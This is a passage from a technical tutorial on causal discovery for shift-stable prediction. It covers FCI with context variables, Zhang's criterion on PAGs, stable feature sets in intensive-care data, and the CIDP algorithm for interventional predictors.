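- If X2 caused X1, then Y would cause X1 by way of X2. The arrowhead at Y on the edge with X1 rules this out, so the edge between X1 and X2 has an arrowhead at X2.
- Knowing Y opens X3 ∘→ Y ←∘ X1. If X1 were a collider between Y and X2, knowing X1 as well would extend the open path to X2. But {X1, Y} separates X3 from X2, so X1 is a non-collider and has a tail on at least one of its two edges. If the tail is on the edge with Y, then X1 causes Y and thereby X2. X1 is a cause of X2 either way, which gives X1 → X2.

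No rule settles the circles at X1 and X3 on their edges with Y.

Next, the analyst pools data from α = 4 and α = 8, adds the context variable E, and runs FCI again. There are now ten pairs of variables, and FCI can separate five of them.

| Pair | Separating set | Also found without E? |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X3 | empty | Yes |
| X2, X3 | {X1, Y} | Yes |
| E, Y | empty | No |
| E, X3 | empty | No |
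| E, X2 | {X1, Y} | No |

The independence of E and Y is the informative one. The chain E–X1–Y has ends that do not share an edge, and the set stored for them is empty, so X1 is a collider. This puts an arrowhead at X1 on its edge with Y. The edge already had an arrowhead at Y, so it becomes X1 ↔ Y. The two results are

```
One environment:   X3 ∘→ Y,  X1 ∘→ Y,  Y → X2,  X1 → X2
With E:            X3 ∘→ Y,  X1 ↔ Y,   Y → X2,  X1 → X2,  E → X1
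```

Among the measured variables, this is the only mark that the extra environment changes, and it shows that a stable set cannot contain X1.

FCI would have oriented X1 ↔ Y even without background knowledge, because the collider follows from the tests alone. If X1 did cause Y, E and Y would be dependent and conditioning on X1 would make them independent, so X1 would be a non-collider on E–X1–Y. The tests would then be consistent with both E → X1 → Y and E ← X1 ↔ Y. Deciding between them requires the assumption that E is exogenous, which rules out any arrow into E and leaves only the graph in which X1 causes Y.

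The result also depends on the choice of independence test. In this example, changing α from 4 to 8 raises the variance of X1 from 0.17 to 0.65 but leaves its mean unchanged. E and X1 are therefore uncorrelated, so a test based on correlation would miss the edge between them. A test that compares variances as well as means would find it. Mooij and colleagues used both kinds of test in their experiments.

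They show that FCI with JCI background knowledge is sound, so every mark it places is correct if the assumptions hold and the tests make no errors. They did not know whether it is also complete, so it might leave some circles that the data and background knowledge together would resolve.

### Reading the shifts from the graph

In a PAG that includes E, the variables whose mechanisms may have changed are the possible children of E, meaning those joined to E by an edge with no arrowhead at E. In the four-variable example, X1 is the only one. Subbaswamy and Saria propose that analysts consult this list when deciding which variables to declare mutable.

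The list of possible children of E can be long. Subbaswamy and Saria pooled records of 24,787 intensive-care patients from three hospitals, with 18 features and death in the hospital as the target. They ran FCI with the hospital as E and found 12 possible children, including age, bicarbonate level, type of admission and the time of day of laboratory tests. A model protected against changes in all 12 could use only 7 features. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, was 0.69 at the training hospital and 0.73 and 0.72 at the other two. When they declared only admission type and test time mutable, the model kept 13 features and its AUROC was 0.83, 0.87 and 0.82, respectively.

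They shortened the list because a change in physiology may be clinically meaningful and should affect predictions, whereas an administrative change should not. That is a judgement about the application, and the guarantee of stability no longer covers the other ten variables. They had also simulated the test times themselves, so that the association between test time and death ran in opposite directions at two of the hospitals. They knew in advance that this variable would cause trouble, which an analyst with real data would not.

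Some variables on the list may have mechanisms that did not change. For example, hospitals might differ only in how readily they order a lactate test. If a test order makes treatment with fluids more likely, and unrecorded severity influences both the test order and fluids, the graph is hospital → test order → fluids, with test order ↔ fluids. The directed path is open unless we condition on the test order, but doing so opens the path through the double-headed arrow, because the test order is a collider on it. No set separates the hospital from fluids, so FCI joins them and fluids appear on the list, although every hospital decides on fluids in the same way. According to *Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data* (2023), algorithms of this kind produce a candidate set of changed variables as a by-product, and one of them is known to recover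 the true set if there are no unmeasured common causes.

An unmeasured variable can also lengthen the list if its distribution differs between environments. If one hospital's patients are sicker and nobody recorded severity, every variable that severity directly affects looks like a child of E. The graph does not show that these entries all come from the difference in severity.

### How the algorithms compare

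Mooij and colleagues tested several algorithms on random linear models in which each context variable acted on one measured variable. The smaller models had 4 measured variables, usually 2 context variables, and 500 samples per environment. They ran one algorithm, ASD, in different ways to isolate the benefit of JCI. ASD searches for the graph that conflicts least with the independence test results, giving more weight to strong dependences.

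With only the baseline environment, ASD detected causal relations little better than guessing. Pooling the data without context columns, or testing each environment separately and combining the results, did no better. With the context columns, ASD's highest-confidence predictions were correct, even without information about which variables the interventions acted on. Most of the improvement came from adding the columns, and assuming exogeneity helped a little more. Assuming randomization or genericity did not help ASD learn causal relations among the measured variables, though assuming randomization did help it learn which variables the context affected.

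Another version of ASD assumed that each intervention completely replaced the usual causes of a known variable. It outperformed the JCI versions when this was true, but did poorly on nearly every task when the interventions only modified a mechanism. Changes between hospitals are more likely to modify mechanisms than to replace them completely.

The larger models had 11 measured variables and 9 context variables. ASD was too slow for these, so the comparison included only the faster methods.

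| Algorithm | How it works | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| ASD with JCI | Searches for the graph that conflicts least with the tests | More accurate than FCI on the small models; feasible only for a few variables |
| FCI with JCI | Skeleton, colliders, orientation rules | Almost perfect precision on its more confident claims in the large models; slow with many context variables |
| LCD (local causal discovery) | Looks for a variable that separates a context variable from another variable, and infers that the first causes the second | About as precise as FCI with JCI on the large models, and much faster |
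| ICP (invariant causal prediction) | Finds all sets that make a variable independent of the context, and keeps what they have in common | Similar accuracy to LCD, but slower |

FCI was slow because it conditioned on a large share of the 512 subsets of the nine context variables before finding a separating set. LCD is attractively simple, but LCD and ICP output only claims that one variable causes another, never that it does not, so they would not produce the arrowheads that identify X1 ↔ Y. The models in these simulations were also linear with normal noise, as the tests assume.

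The immune-cell experiments were a harder test. They measured 11 proteins and related molecules in single cells under 14 conditions. Mooij and colleagues used 8 of these conditions, with 6,564 cells in total. Researchers usually judge algorithms on these data against a "consensus network" from the biological literature, although they dispute its accuracy and completeness. FCI with all three JCI assumptions oriented most edges, and its graph resembled the consensus network, with some edges reversed. FCI without context columns did much worse. But methods that had to learn what each reagent acted on agreed with one another less than methods that took these targets from the literature. Mooij and colleagues suggest that the data may not contain enough signal to learn these targets. Even a graph that resembles the right network gives limited reassurance to an analyst choosing features, because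 a reversed edge can matter a great deal.

### Unknown targets and changing systems

The targets of an intervention are the variables whose mechanisms it changes directly. In observational data, such as records from several hospitals, the analyst seldom knows them. *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (2019) proves that if there are no unmeasured common causes, the data can in principle narrow the graph down to the same equivalence class whether or not the analyst knows the targets.

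Unmeasured common causes make the problem harder. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) considers two environments and an unmeasured variable U that affects both a treatment and an outcome. If there is a single unknown change, the data can show whether it is in U's effect on the treatment or on the outcome. But if the noise in both U and the treatment changes, data from the two environments do not determine the treatment's effect on the outcome. The method uses higher-order moments, such as skewness, which add no information when all the variables are normal, as they are within each environment of the four-variable example.

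Other methods add assumptions about the form of the mechanisms. *MetaCaDI* (2025) learns from several environments with unknown interventions and, in practice, assumes that each variable is a function of its causes plus noise. Its graphs have only single-headed arrows, so they cannot represent X1 ↔ Y. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding via Multi-domain Identifiable Representation* (2026) allows unmeasured common causes but assumes a linear model. It can handle unknown intervention targets if the interventions are diverse enough, a condition that fails when two variables always change together.

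The number of environments may also be a constraint. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) cites one line of earlier work whose guarantees require the number of additional datasets to grow at least in proportion to the number of variables, and another whose guarantees hold only as the number of datasets goes to infinity. A study with three hospitals and 19 variables would satisfy neither condition. FCI doesn't need a minimum number of environments, since it leaves a circle wherever the data are insufficient.

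An intervention may change which variables affect its target, as well as how strongly they affect it. *Bayesian causal discovery from unknown general interventions* (2023) covers this case by learning a new set of direct causes for each target. It could in principle detect that doctors at one source hospital treat patients based on what they see at the bedside. JCI represents such differences in a union graph, which can contain a cycle even if no single environment does. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a car whose engine drives the wheels when it goes uphill, but whose wheels drive the engine when it goes downhill. FCI assumes that there are no cycles, although it did surprisingly well in simulations that contained them.

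When data drift over time, the analyst can use time as a context variable. A variable whose mechanism changes after a new policy then appears as a child of time. Several older methods do this, but some of them assume there are no unmeasured common causes. A single time variable also has the same weakness as a single hospital label when several mechanisms drift together.

Mechanisms can also appear to change because of selection, meaning which cases enter the data. If a hospital starts to transfer its sickest patients elsewhere, associations among the remaining patients may change even though every mechanism stays the same. Mooij and colleagues assume no selection bias. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), methods for unknown targets need assumptions that distinguish changes in mechanisms from changes in selection or confounding. *Characterization and Learning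 of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) allows for selection after an intervention, as when only patients who complete a treatment stay in the records. It defines a finer equivalence class that can determine whether some direct links exist where earlier definitions could not, but it assumes the intervention targets are known.

An analyst with data from only one environment can try to create others by subsampling. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws subsamples in which the distribution of possible causes differs, then looks for sets of variables given which the distribution of an effect stays the same. It reports running times up to 25 times shorter than competing methods'. The method assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes, and the four-variable example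 shows why this assumption is needed. Subsampling on the values of X1 and X3 leaves the distribution of Y given X1 and X3 unchanged, whether X1 causes Y or only shares a cause with it. The coefficient α is the same in every subsample, so the analyst cannot learn from them whether that distribution would change if α did.

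## Finding feature sets that are stable in every graph of the class

A PAG represents what can be learned about causes from the data, but the analyst has to specify which mechanisms may change in future. Subbaswamy and Saria define an **invariance specification** as a pair ⟨P, M⟩, where P is a PAG and M is the set of mutable variables. The pair describes a family of environments that share one ADMG, known only to belong to the class that P represents, and differ only in the mechanisms of the variables in M.

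To test whether a feature set is stable, they take each ADMG in the class and give every mutable variable an extra parent S, which stands for whatever changes that variable's mechanism. They then check whether the feature set m-separates Y from all these extra parents. A feature set that passes in every ADMG of the class is stable. The set of mutable variables, M, cannot include Y, because if the mechanism of Y can change, S is a direct cause of Y and, as Subbaswamy and colleagues point out, no feature set is stable.

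The PAG would no longer be a PAG if S were drawn in it, though drawing it there would be simpler. In the single-environment PAG of the four-variable example, an arrow S → X1 would make X1 → X2 look visible, because S has no edge to X2. If X1 and X2 had an unmeasured common cause, a genuine PAG would show an edge between S and X2. There is no data on S to test for that edge, so its absence from the drawing is not evidence against a common cause.

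### Recorded shifts and declared shifts

Suppose the data record the shift as a context variable E, and the analyst has labels for Y in the environments that E distinguishes. Equivalent graphs imply the same separations among recorded variables, so if a set Z separates Y from E in one graph of the class, it does so in all of them. The analyst can check this with an independence test on the pooled data, without orienting any edges. This is why the circle at X3 was harmless in the pooled example.

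A harder case is the pair E → X1 → Y and E ← X1 ↔ Y, which independence tests cannot distinguish. In both graphs X1 separates Y from E, so the distribution of Y given X1 is the same in all the recorded environments. If a later change S alters the mechanism of X1, {X1} stays stable in the first graph, but in the second, conditioning on X1 opens the path S → X1 ↔ Y. The independence test therefore establishes stability only across the recorded environments. To extend the conclusion to further changes in the mechanism of X1, the analyst must also assume that E is exogenous, which rules out the second graph because X1 causes E there.

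Orientation matters much more if the analyst has only declared a shift, as she must when her data come from one environment. She then has no column E to test against, so she has to work out from the graph what a change in the mutable variable would affect.

An analyst who wants to guard against only some of the recorded shifts can't rely on a statistical test alone. In Subbaswamy and Saria's intensive-care data, the hospital possibly affects bicarbonate level, and a double-headed arrow joins bicarbonate to death. Conditioning on bicarbonate therefore opens a path from the hospital to death, and a test of death against the hospital rejects any feature set that includes bicarbonate. An analyst who accepts shifts in physiology and worries only about the timing of laboratory tests would not want to reject a set for that reason. But the statistical test doesn't show which difference between the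 hospitals caused the rejection, so she has to trace the paths in the graph that start at laboratory test timing.

In those data, a model with all 18 features had a median AUROC of 0.88 at the training hospital but 0.86 and 0.80 at the other two, where it lost its advantage over the 13-feature model. Subbaswamy and Saria also trained each kind of model at different hospitals and compared how the models ranked the same patients by risk. The median rank correlation was 0.82 with all the features, 0.86 when they guarded against shifts in admission type and test time, and 0.90 when they guarded against every shift they had detected. With all the features, the correlation fell as low as 0.34 in some repetitions.

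Finally, edge orientation matters if the target environment has no labels. The analyst has a column that marks the shift, but she cannot test whether Y is independent of it given a feature set, and must infer this from the tests she can run.

### Zhang's criterion

Checking every ADMG in a class is not feasible, because a PAG can represent infinitely many graphs with unmeasured variables. Zhang (2008) proved a criterion that needs only the PAG (Theorem 30 of *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs*). It determines when P(Y | Z) is invariant under interventions on a set of variables, meaning that it is the same before and after the interventions. To connect this with shifts, one can represent each intervention by a "policy variable", an extra parent of the intervened variable with no other edges. Invariance then means that Y is separated from the policy variables given Z, which is the separation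 criterion above with the policy variables in place of S.

The difficulty with paths in a PAG is that circles can hide whether a variable is a collider. Zhang's theorem uses only paths on which this is settled for every interior variable, which Maathuis and Colombo call *definite-status paths*. An interior variable W has definite status if

- both neighbouring edges have an arrowhead at W, which makes it a collider, or
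- at least one neighbouring edge has a tail at W, which makes it a definite non-collider, or
- both neighbouring edges have a circle at W and its two neighbours on the path share no edge, which also makes it a definite non-collider. (If W were a collider here, the independences would have revealed it.)

Such a path is open given Z under the usual m-separation rule. The criterion in the appendix of *I-SPEC* has a misprint that requires the definite non-colliders on an open path to be in Z, when they must be outside it.

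X is a *possible ancestor* of V if some path from X to V has no arrowhead pointing back towards X, which means that X causes V in at least one graph of the class. PossAn(Z) is the set of possible ancestors of members of Z. P(Y | Z) is invariant in every graph of the class if and only if every mutable variable X meets the condition in its row.

| Position of X | Condition on open definite-status paths between X and Y |
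|---|---|
| X ∈ Z | Given Z∖{X}, every such path leaves X by a visible edge |
| X ∉ Z, X ∈ PossAn(Z) | Given Z, there is no such path |
| X ∉ Z, X ∉ PossAn(Z) | Given Z, every such path has an arrowhead at X |

Tracing the shift along paths from S explains all three conditions. Every path from S enters X by an arrowhead, so X is a collider if the next edge on the path has an arrowhead at X and a non-collider if it has a tail there.

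If X is one of the features, the shift can pass through X only on paths where X is a collider. A path that leaves X by a visible edge is safe because X is a non-collider on it, so conditioning on X blocks the path. An invisible edge is unsafe because its two endpoints may also share an unmeasured common cause, and the path through that cause has an arrowhead at X, which makes X a collider.

If X is not a feature but may affect one, the shift can pass through X whether or not X is a collider on the path. A non-collider blocks the path only if it is itself a feature, and a collider can let the shift through if one of its descendants is a feature.

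In the remaining case, neither X nor any effect of X is a feature. The shift can then pass through X only on paths where X is a non-collider, so paths with an arrowhead at X do not transmit it.

Zhang illustrates the theorem with an invented study of income, parents' smoking habits, smoking, genotype and lung cancer. Genotype affects both smoking and cancer, and smoking affects cancer. Income and parents' habits each have an edge into smoking but none into cancer, so the edge smoking → cancer is visible. The edge genotype → cancer is not visible. Suppose the target is cancer and the features are smoking and genotype.

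- If smoking is mutable, the only open path to consider is smoking → cancer, which is visible, so the set is stable.
- If income is mutable, smoking and genotype close every definite-status path from income to cancer, so the set is again stable.
- If genotype is mutable, the path genotype → cancer leaves genotype by an invisible edge. The PAG cannot guarantee stability, because genotype and cancer might have an unmeasured common cause.

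Dropping genotype from the features would make the set unstable when smoking is mutable, because the path smoking ← genotype → cancer would be open and has an arrowhead at smoking. For example, an anti-smoking campaign could change the mix of genotypes among people who still smoke, which would change the cancer rate among smokers.

Zhang reports that whenever a path between two variables is open in one of the MAGs, the PAG contains an open definite-status path between them, though not necessarily along the same route. Checking only definite-status paths therefore misses no connection that exists in some member of the class. It also avoids rejecting sets that are stable. Take four variables A, B, C and Y, with a ∘–∘ edge between every pair except A and Y. B and C have no definite status on the path A–B–C–Y, so a cautious rule that treats such paths as possibly open would not certify {B, C}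 against a shift in A. But B and C separate A from Y in every graph of the class. They are non-colliders on the two definite-status paths, A–B–Y and A–C–Y, so conditioning on them closes both, and Zhang's criterion correctly accepts the set. An earlier criterion by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines used the cautious rule and so was sufficient but not necessary.

The theorem's criterion is both necessary and sufficient, so if a feature set fails it, then in at least one graph of the class the features do not separate Y from the shift. Subbaswamy and Saria conclude that, if faithfulness holds, any stable feature set that dataset-comparison methods can find from the same input also satisfies the criterion.

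### What the edge between a mutable variable and the target decides

A single-edge path has no interior variables, so it always has definite status and no feature set can close it. The theorem therefore applies directly when a mutable variable X shares an edge with Y.

| Edge in the PAG | Consequence |
|---|---|
| X → Y, visible | Every stable set contains X |
| Arrowhead at X (X ↔ Y, X ← Y or X ←∘ Y) | No stable set contains X or anything X may affect |
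| X → Y, invisible; X ∘→ Y; or X ∘–∘ Y | No feature set is stable in every graph of the class |

In the intensive-care data, double-headed arrows connected death to both test time and admission type. Once the analysts had declared these two variables mutable, they therefore could not use either one as a feature, or any variable that either might affect.

The circle mark at X makes the third row so restrictive. A circle at the other end of the edge, or on an edge elsewhere in the graph, often makes no difference.

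### Checking the criterion on one MAG

Tracing definite-status paths by hand is laborious, and standard software works with ordinary graphs. Building on a result of Maathuis and Colombo, Subbaswamy and Saria show that for each mutable variable X, it is enough to examine one MAG from the class that has no more arrowheads at X than the PAG has.

*Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016) gives a recipe for building one. Turn every ∘→ edge into →. Then give each ∘–∘ edge a single direction, without creating a cycle or a collider whose two neighbours share no edge. It is always possible to do this without adding an arrowhead at X. Call the result R. The three conditions become ordinary m-separation checks:

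- If X ∈ Z, delete from R the edges out of X that are visible in the PAG, and check that Z∖{X} separates X from Y.
- If X ∉ Z but X ∈ PossAn(Z), check that Z separates X from Y in R itself.
- If X ∉ Z and X ∉ PossAn(Z), delete every edge into X from R, and check that Z separates X from Y.

The choice of MAG matters because two of these checks delete edges. In the four-variable example with one environment, the PAG has X1 ∘→ Y, so R must contain X1 → Y. The third check for {X3} then keeps that edge and correctly rejects the set. In the equivalent MAG with X1 ↔ Y, the check would delete the edge because it has an arrowhead at X1, and {X3} would be declared stable, which is wrong for every graph in the class in which X1 causes Y. Maathuis and Colombo give a similar example for choosing adjustment variables, where one extra arrowhead makes their test reject a problem that has a solution.

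If M contains several variables, each may need its own R, because orienting a ∘–∘ edge away from one variable points it at another. The set Z must pass for every variable in M.

### The example with one environment

Suppose the analyst in the four-variable example has data only from the environment with α = 4 and declares X1 mutable in the invariance specification. The edge X1 ∘→ Y falls in the third row of the table of edges, so the criterion rejects all eight subsets of {X1, X2, X3}. The four that contain X1 fail because X1 ∘→ Y is not a visible edge out of X1. The sets {X2} and {X2, X3} fail because X1 affects X2 and has an open path to Y. The empty set and {X3} fail because X1 ∘→ Y has no definite arrowhead at X1.

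The rejection is not excessive caution. The original model, in which an unmeasured U links X1 and Y, has a twin in which X1 causes Y:

```
X1 = noise (variance 0.17)
Y  = 0.5·X3 + 1.18·X1 + noise (variance 0.025)
X2 = 0.2·Y − X1 + noise (variance 0.01)
```

With unrounded coefficients, the twin produces the same joint distribution of X1, X2, X3 and Y as the original at α = 4. Suppose the mechanism of X1 changes so that the variance of X1 rises from 0.17 to 0.26. In the original model, α changes from 4 to −5, while in the twin the noise in X1 becomes larger. Two regressions fitted before the change have the following mean squared errors.

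| Features | Before, either model | After, X1 ↔ Y (original) | After, X1 → Y (twin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| X1, X3 | 0.025 | 1.21 | 0.025 |

Each regression stays accurate in one model but not in the other. More data from the first environment would not help the analyst choose, because both models imply the same joint distribution in that environment.

Unlabelled data from the new environment could help if she assumes that only the mechanism of X1 has changed. She cannot test Y's dependence on the environment, but she can regress X2 on X1 in both environments. In the twin, the slope stays at −0.76 because X1 separates X2 from the environment. In the original, it moves from −0.76 to −1.19 because conditioning on X1 opens the path E → X1 ↔ Y → X2. A change in slope would therefore rule out the twin, but not if the mechanism of X2 might also have changed.

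### Which background knowledge would help

An expert may be able to resolve the circle at X1 without further data, but her two possible answers are not equally useful. If she knows that X1 does not cause Y, the edge becomes X1 ↔ Y, which is in the second row of the table of edges. X1 and X2 are then excluded, and the empty set and {X3} are stable.

If the expert knows that X1 causes Y, the edge becomes X1 → Y, but it stays in the third row because it is still invisible, meaning that an unmeasured variable may also affect both X1 and Y. If one does, two paths connect S to Y: S → X1 → Y and S → X1 ↔ Y. Conditioning on X1 is the only way to close the first path, but it opens the second, so no feature set is stable. To justify {X1, X3}, the expert has to know both that X1 causes Y and that the two have no unmeasured common cause.

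This requirement is hard to meet in medicine. Clinicians can often say with confidence that a treatment affects an outcome, but they can seldom be sure that the records include every reason the treatment was given.

A recorded variable can sometimes provide the information that would otherwise come from an expert. In the aspirin version of the example, suppose the price of aspirin varies between patients of the same hospital and affects how much they take. If price is independent of lung cancer but related to aspirin use, then aspirin use must be a collider between them, and FCI puts an arrowhead at aspirin on its edge with cancer. Price then provides the same information as a context variable, using data from a single environment.

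With labelled data from α = 4 and α = 8, E provides that information. The analyst can test whether Y is independent of E given X3, or she can declare X1 mutable and apply Zhang's criterion to the pooled PAG. In that PAG, X1 is not a possible ancestor of X3, and the only open path from X1 to Y is X1 ↔ Y, which has an arrowhead at X1. Both methods accept {X3} and the empty set, though the empty set predicts slightly less well.

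### The cost of searching

A specification may allow many stable sets, and the analyst wants the one that predicts best. The algorithm of Subbaswamy and Saria checks every subset of the features for stability and keeps the stable candidate with the lowest error on held-out source data. It also considers interventional predictors, which can use features that no stable set contains. Comparing candidates on source data is reasonable because they have all passed the stability check. But the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature. The 18 features of the intensive-care study have 262,144 subsets, and 30 features would have more than a billion. Subbaswamy and Saria note that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

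Checking whether any stable set exists can be much easier. With a single recorded context variable E, the analyst only needs to check that E and Y share no edge in the skeleton that FCI has already learned. If they share none, a lemma of Maathuis and Colombo gives a separating set without a search. The set contains every variable that can be reached from Y along a path on which all interior variables are colliders and every variable is an ancestor of Y or E. In the pooled example, this set is {X3} for the MAG with X3 → Y.

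This set is usually not the best one. An exogenous E has no measured causes, so the set contains only direct or indirect causes of Y. It leaves out every effect of Y, even symptoms whose mechanisms never change and that might predict Y very well. The analyst still has to compare subsets to find out which effects the model can safely include.

She can reduce the number of subsets in several ways, which differ in which sets they preserve. Using the table of edges removes only sets that would fail the check anyway. In the intensive-care data, excluding test time and admission type cuts the number of candidates to a quarter without losing a stable set.

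Other methods rule out feature sets without checking whether they are stable. Subbaswamy and Saria mention greedy searches, which change the feature set one step at a time, and L1 regularization, a penalty that pushes the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Another option is to search within the target's Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the target. Stability is still guaranteed as long as each remaining set must pass the criterion, but the search may miss the best stable set, or every useful one.

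In the four-variable example at α = 4, Y has a correlation of 0.95 with X1 but only 0.10 with X3. An L1 penalty strong enough to remove any feature is therefore likely to remove X3 and keep X1, which leaves the empty set as the only stable set. A greedy search that starts from the empty set, adds one feature at a time and accepts only stable sets can also miss a useful set. In Zhang's smoking study with smoking mutable, {smoking, genotype} is stable but neither {smoking} nor {genotype} is, so this search would never reach {smoking, genotype}.

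The timing of pruning also matters. Dropping a feature after the graph is known only shortens the list of candidates, but dropping it before running FCI also removes the tests that involve it. For example, the price of aspirin is uncorrelated with lung cancer, so an analyst who first screens out features unrelated to the target would discard it and lose the evidence for an arrowhead at aspirin use.

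## Predicting with interventional distributions from a partial graph

In the four-variable example, the stable set {X3} leaves about 99 per cent of the variance of Y unexplained. It excludes X2, which carries information about Y because it is an effect of Y. X2 also depends on X1, so interpreting X2 requires X1. But an ordinary regression that includes X1 also learns the relation between X1 and the unmeasured U, which changes between environments. An **interventional predictor** uses X1 to interpret X2 but not to infer U. It estimates Y as if someone had set the mutable variables from outside, overriding the mechanisms that usually generate them.

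### What setting a variable from outside removes

If the full graph is known, the joint distribution in the example is a product with one factor for each mechanism:

```
P(U) · P(X3) · P(Y | X3, U) · P(X1 | U) · P(X2 | Y, X1)
```

Only P(X1 | U) contains the changing coefficient α. Setting X1 from outside, written do(X1), replaces its mechanism with a constant, so this factor disappears and the other four stay as they were. Summing over U turns P(U)·P(Y | X3, U) into P(Y | X3). Dividing by the total over all values of Y then gives the predictor:

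```
P(Y | do(X1), X2, X3) = P(Y | X3) · P(X2 | Y, X1) / Σy P(y | X3) · P(X2 | y, X1)
```

Nobody has to intervene on a patient to use this formula. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the intervention as hypothetical: it sets each mutable variable to the value that the patient already has. In their aspirin example, the predictor is proportional to P(cancer)·P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin). Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have lung cancer and that chest pain is this common:

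| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80% | 40% |
| No cancer | 20% | 10% |

For a patient without chest pain, the interventional predictor gives a cancer risk of 2.7 per cent if she takes no aspirin and 6.9 per cent if she does, because aspirin may have relieved her pain. The only stable feature set in this example is the empty one, and a predictor that uses it gives every patient a risk of 10 per cent.

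These figures may not match the cancer rates among such patients at any real hospital. Suppose half the patients smoke, and that 18 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers have cancer. If a hospital gives aspirin to all smokers and nobody else, 12.8 per cent of its aspirin users without pain have cancer. If another hospital gives aspirin only to non-smokers, and to all of them, the rate is 1.3 per cent. The interventional predictor gives 6.9 per cent at both, which would be exactly right at a hospital where aspirin use was unrelated to smoking. A conventional model fitted at the first hospital would be right there but almost ten times too high at the second. The interventional predictor's formula is guaranteed to stay the same across hospitals, but its average error may still differ.

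The intervention do(M) deletes every edge into the mutable variables M, including the edges from S, the extra parents that stand for the shifts. S then has no connection to Y in any ADMG of the class, whichever way the unresolved edges point and whatever features the predictor conditions on. Subbaswamy and Saria conclude that P(Y | do(M), Z) is stable for any set Z of features outside M.

Deleting every edge into a variable can also discard stable information. Suppose Y affects a feature W with a strength that varies between environments, and an unmeasured variable influences both Y and W in the same way everywhere. Setting W from outside removes both the unstable effect of Y on W and the stable link through the unmeasured variable. Subbaswamy and colleagues show in their hierarchy of stable distributions that a counterfactual version of W, the value it would have had if Y were zero, removes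 only the unstable link. Computing such values requires stronger assumptions, and the method they cite requires linear mechanisms.

### One formula for every graph

If P(Y | do(M), Z) is stable in every graph of the class, the remaining problem is to compute it from observational data. Different graphs may require different computations.

The original model at α = 4 and its twin from the previous section, in which X1 causes Y, imply the same joint distribution but have different interventional predictors. In the original, the predictor is 0.25·X3 + 2.55·(X1 + X2). In the twin, setting X1 has the same effect on Y as observing it, so the predictor is the ordinary regression, 0.46·X3 + 1.52·X1 + 0.45·X2. Each predictor is stable if its model is true, but for a case with X1 = 0.4, X2 = −0.4 and X3 = 0, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.43.

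A distribution is **identifiable from a PAG** if a single formula correctly computes it from the observed distribution in every graph the PAG represents. As with stable sets, an analyst cannot check each graph separately, so they need a method that works on the PAG itself.

### How CIDP searches for the formula

Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim published such a method, the CIDP algorithm, in 2019. Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues revised it in *Causal Identification under Markov equivalence* (2022). The revised version works as follows.

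A *bucket* is a set of variables joined by paths on which every mark is a circle. The PAG contains little or no information about causal direction inside a bucket, so the algorithm treats the bucket as a unit. A variable with no ∘–∘ edge forms a bucket by itself.

Two variables belong to the same *possible c-component* if they are connected by a path on which every interior variable is a collider and no edge is visible. Such a path can be a single edge. Unmeasured common causes may then link the two variables, directly or through a chain of colliders.

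The central step removes the mechanisms of one bucket B from the joint distribution. A one-step criterion determines when this is possible: no variable outside B may be both a possible descendant of B and in the same possible c-component as a member of B. If the criterion holds, the formula is

```
P(other variables | do(B)) = P(all variables) / P(B | variables that B cannot affect)
```

The division cancels the process that generated B. The condition rules out a hidden common cause of B and one of its effects. With such a cause, their association would mix the effect of B with the influence of the hidden cause, and the division would not separate the two. An earlier criterion, from *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (2018), concerned the possible children of B instead of all its possible descendants. It applies to more cases in a single step, but Jaber and colleagues report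 that its formulas are usually large and may be intractable. They prove that the simpler criterion, based on possible descendants, is still enough for the full algorithm.

To find P(Y | do(M), Z), CIDP goes through three phases:

1. It looks for buckets that contain both a variable to be set and a variable needed for the prediction, meaning Y, a feature in Z or a possible ancestor of either. For each one, it tries to replace the intervention with an ordinary observation. This is legitimate if the two provably have the same consequences for Y in every graph. If they may differ, CIDP returns failure.
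2. It makes the opposite exchange for features in Z, treating an observed feature as set from outside wherever this provably makes no difference.
3. It computes the joint distribution of Y and the remaining features under the intervention, removing one bucket at a time. When no bucket meets the one-step criterion, it tries to split the problem into smaller parts, which may overlap. If it can do neither, it returns failure. Otherwise it divides the result by its total over the values of Y.

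The earlier graph, in which ∘–∘ edges join every pair of A, B, C and Y except A and Y, shows why the first phase is necessary. All four variables form one bucket. If A is mutable, the joint distribution of B, C and Y under do(A) is not identifiable, because A may or may not cause B and C. But B and C separate A from Y, so CIDP can replace do(A) with an observation of A. P(Y | do(A), B, C) is therefore P(Y | A, B, C), which equals P(Y | B, C). Zhang's earlier rules were too conservative to justify this exchange.

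If the PAG is just X ∘–∘ Y, CIDP cannot replace do(X) with an observation of X, so it fails in its first phase. With X ∘→ Y, the two variables are in separate buckets and CIDP fails in its third phase. In both cases the class includes a graph in which X causes Y and an unmeasured variable affects both, and no formula can separate those two sources of association. Interventional prediction therefore does not help when the edge between a mutable variable and the target has a circle at the mutable variable. It helps when that edge has an arrowhead at the mutable variable, as in X1 ↔ Y, because an interventional predictor may then be able to use features that every stable set must exclude.

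### Deriving the example's predictor

The pooled PAG for the four-variable example has the edges

E → X1, X1 ↔ Y, X3 ∘→ Y, Y → X2, X1 → X2.

Every variable is its own bucket, so the first phase has nothing to do. The second changes nothing either, because observing X2 or X3 may tell us something about Y that setting it would not. In the third phase, CIDP has to remove the mechanism of X1. The only possible descendant of X1 is X2. The edge X1 → X2 is visible, and Y is not a collider on the other route, X1 ↔ Y → X2, so X2 is outside the possible c-component of X1. The one-step criterion holds, and the formula gives

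```
P(E, X2, X3, Y | do(X1)) = P(E, X1, X2, X3, Y) / P(X1 | E, X3, Y)
                         = P(E, X3, Y) · P(X2 | E, X1, X3, Y)
```

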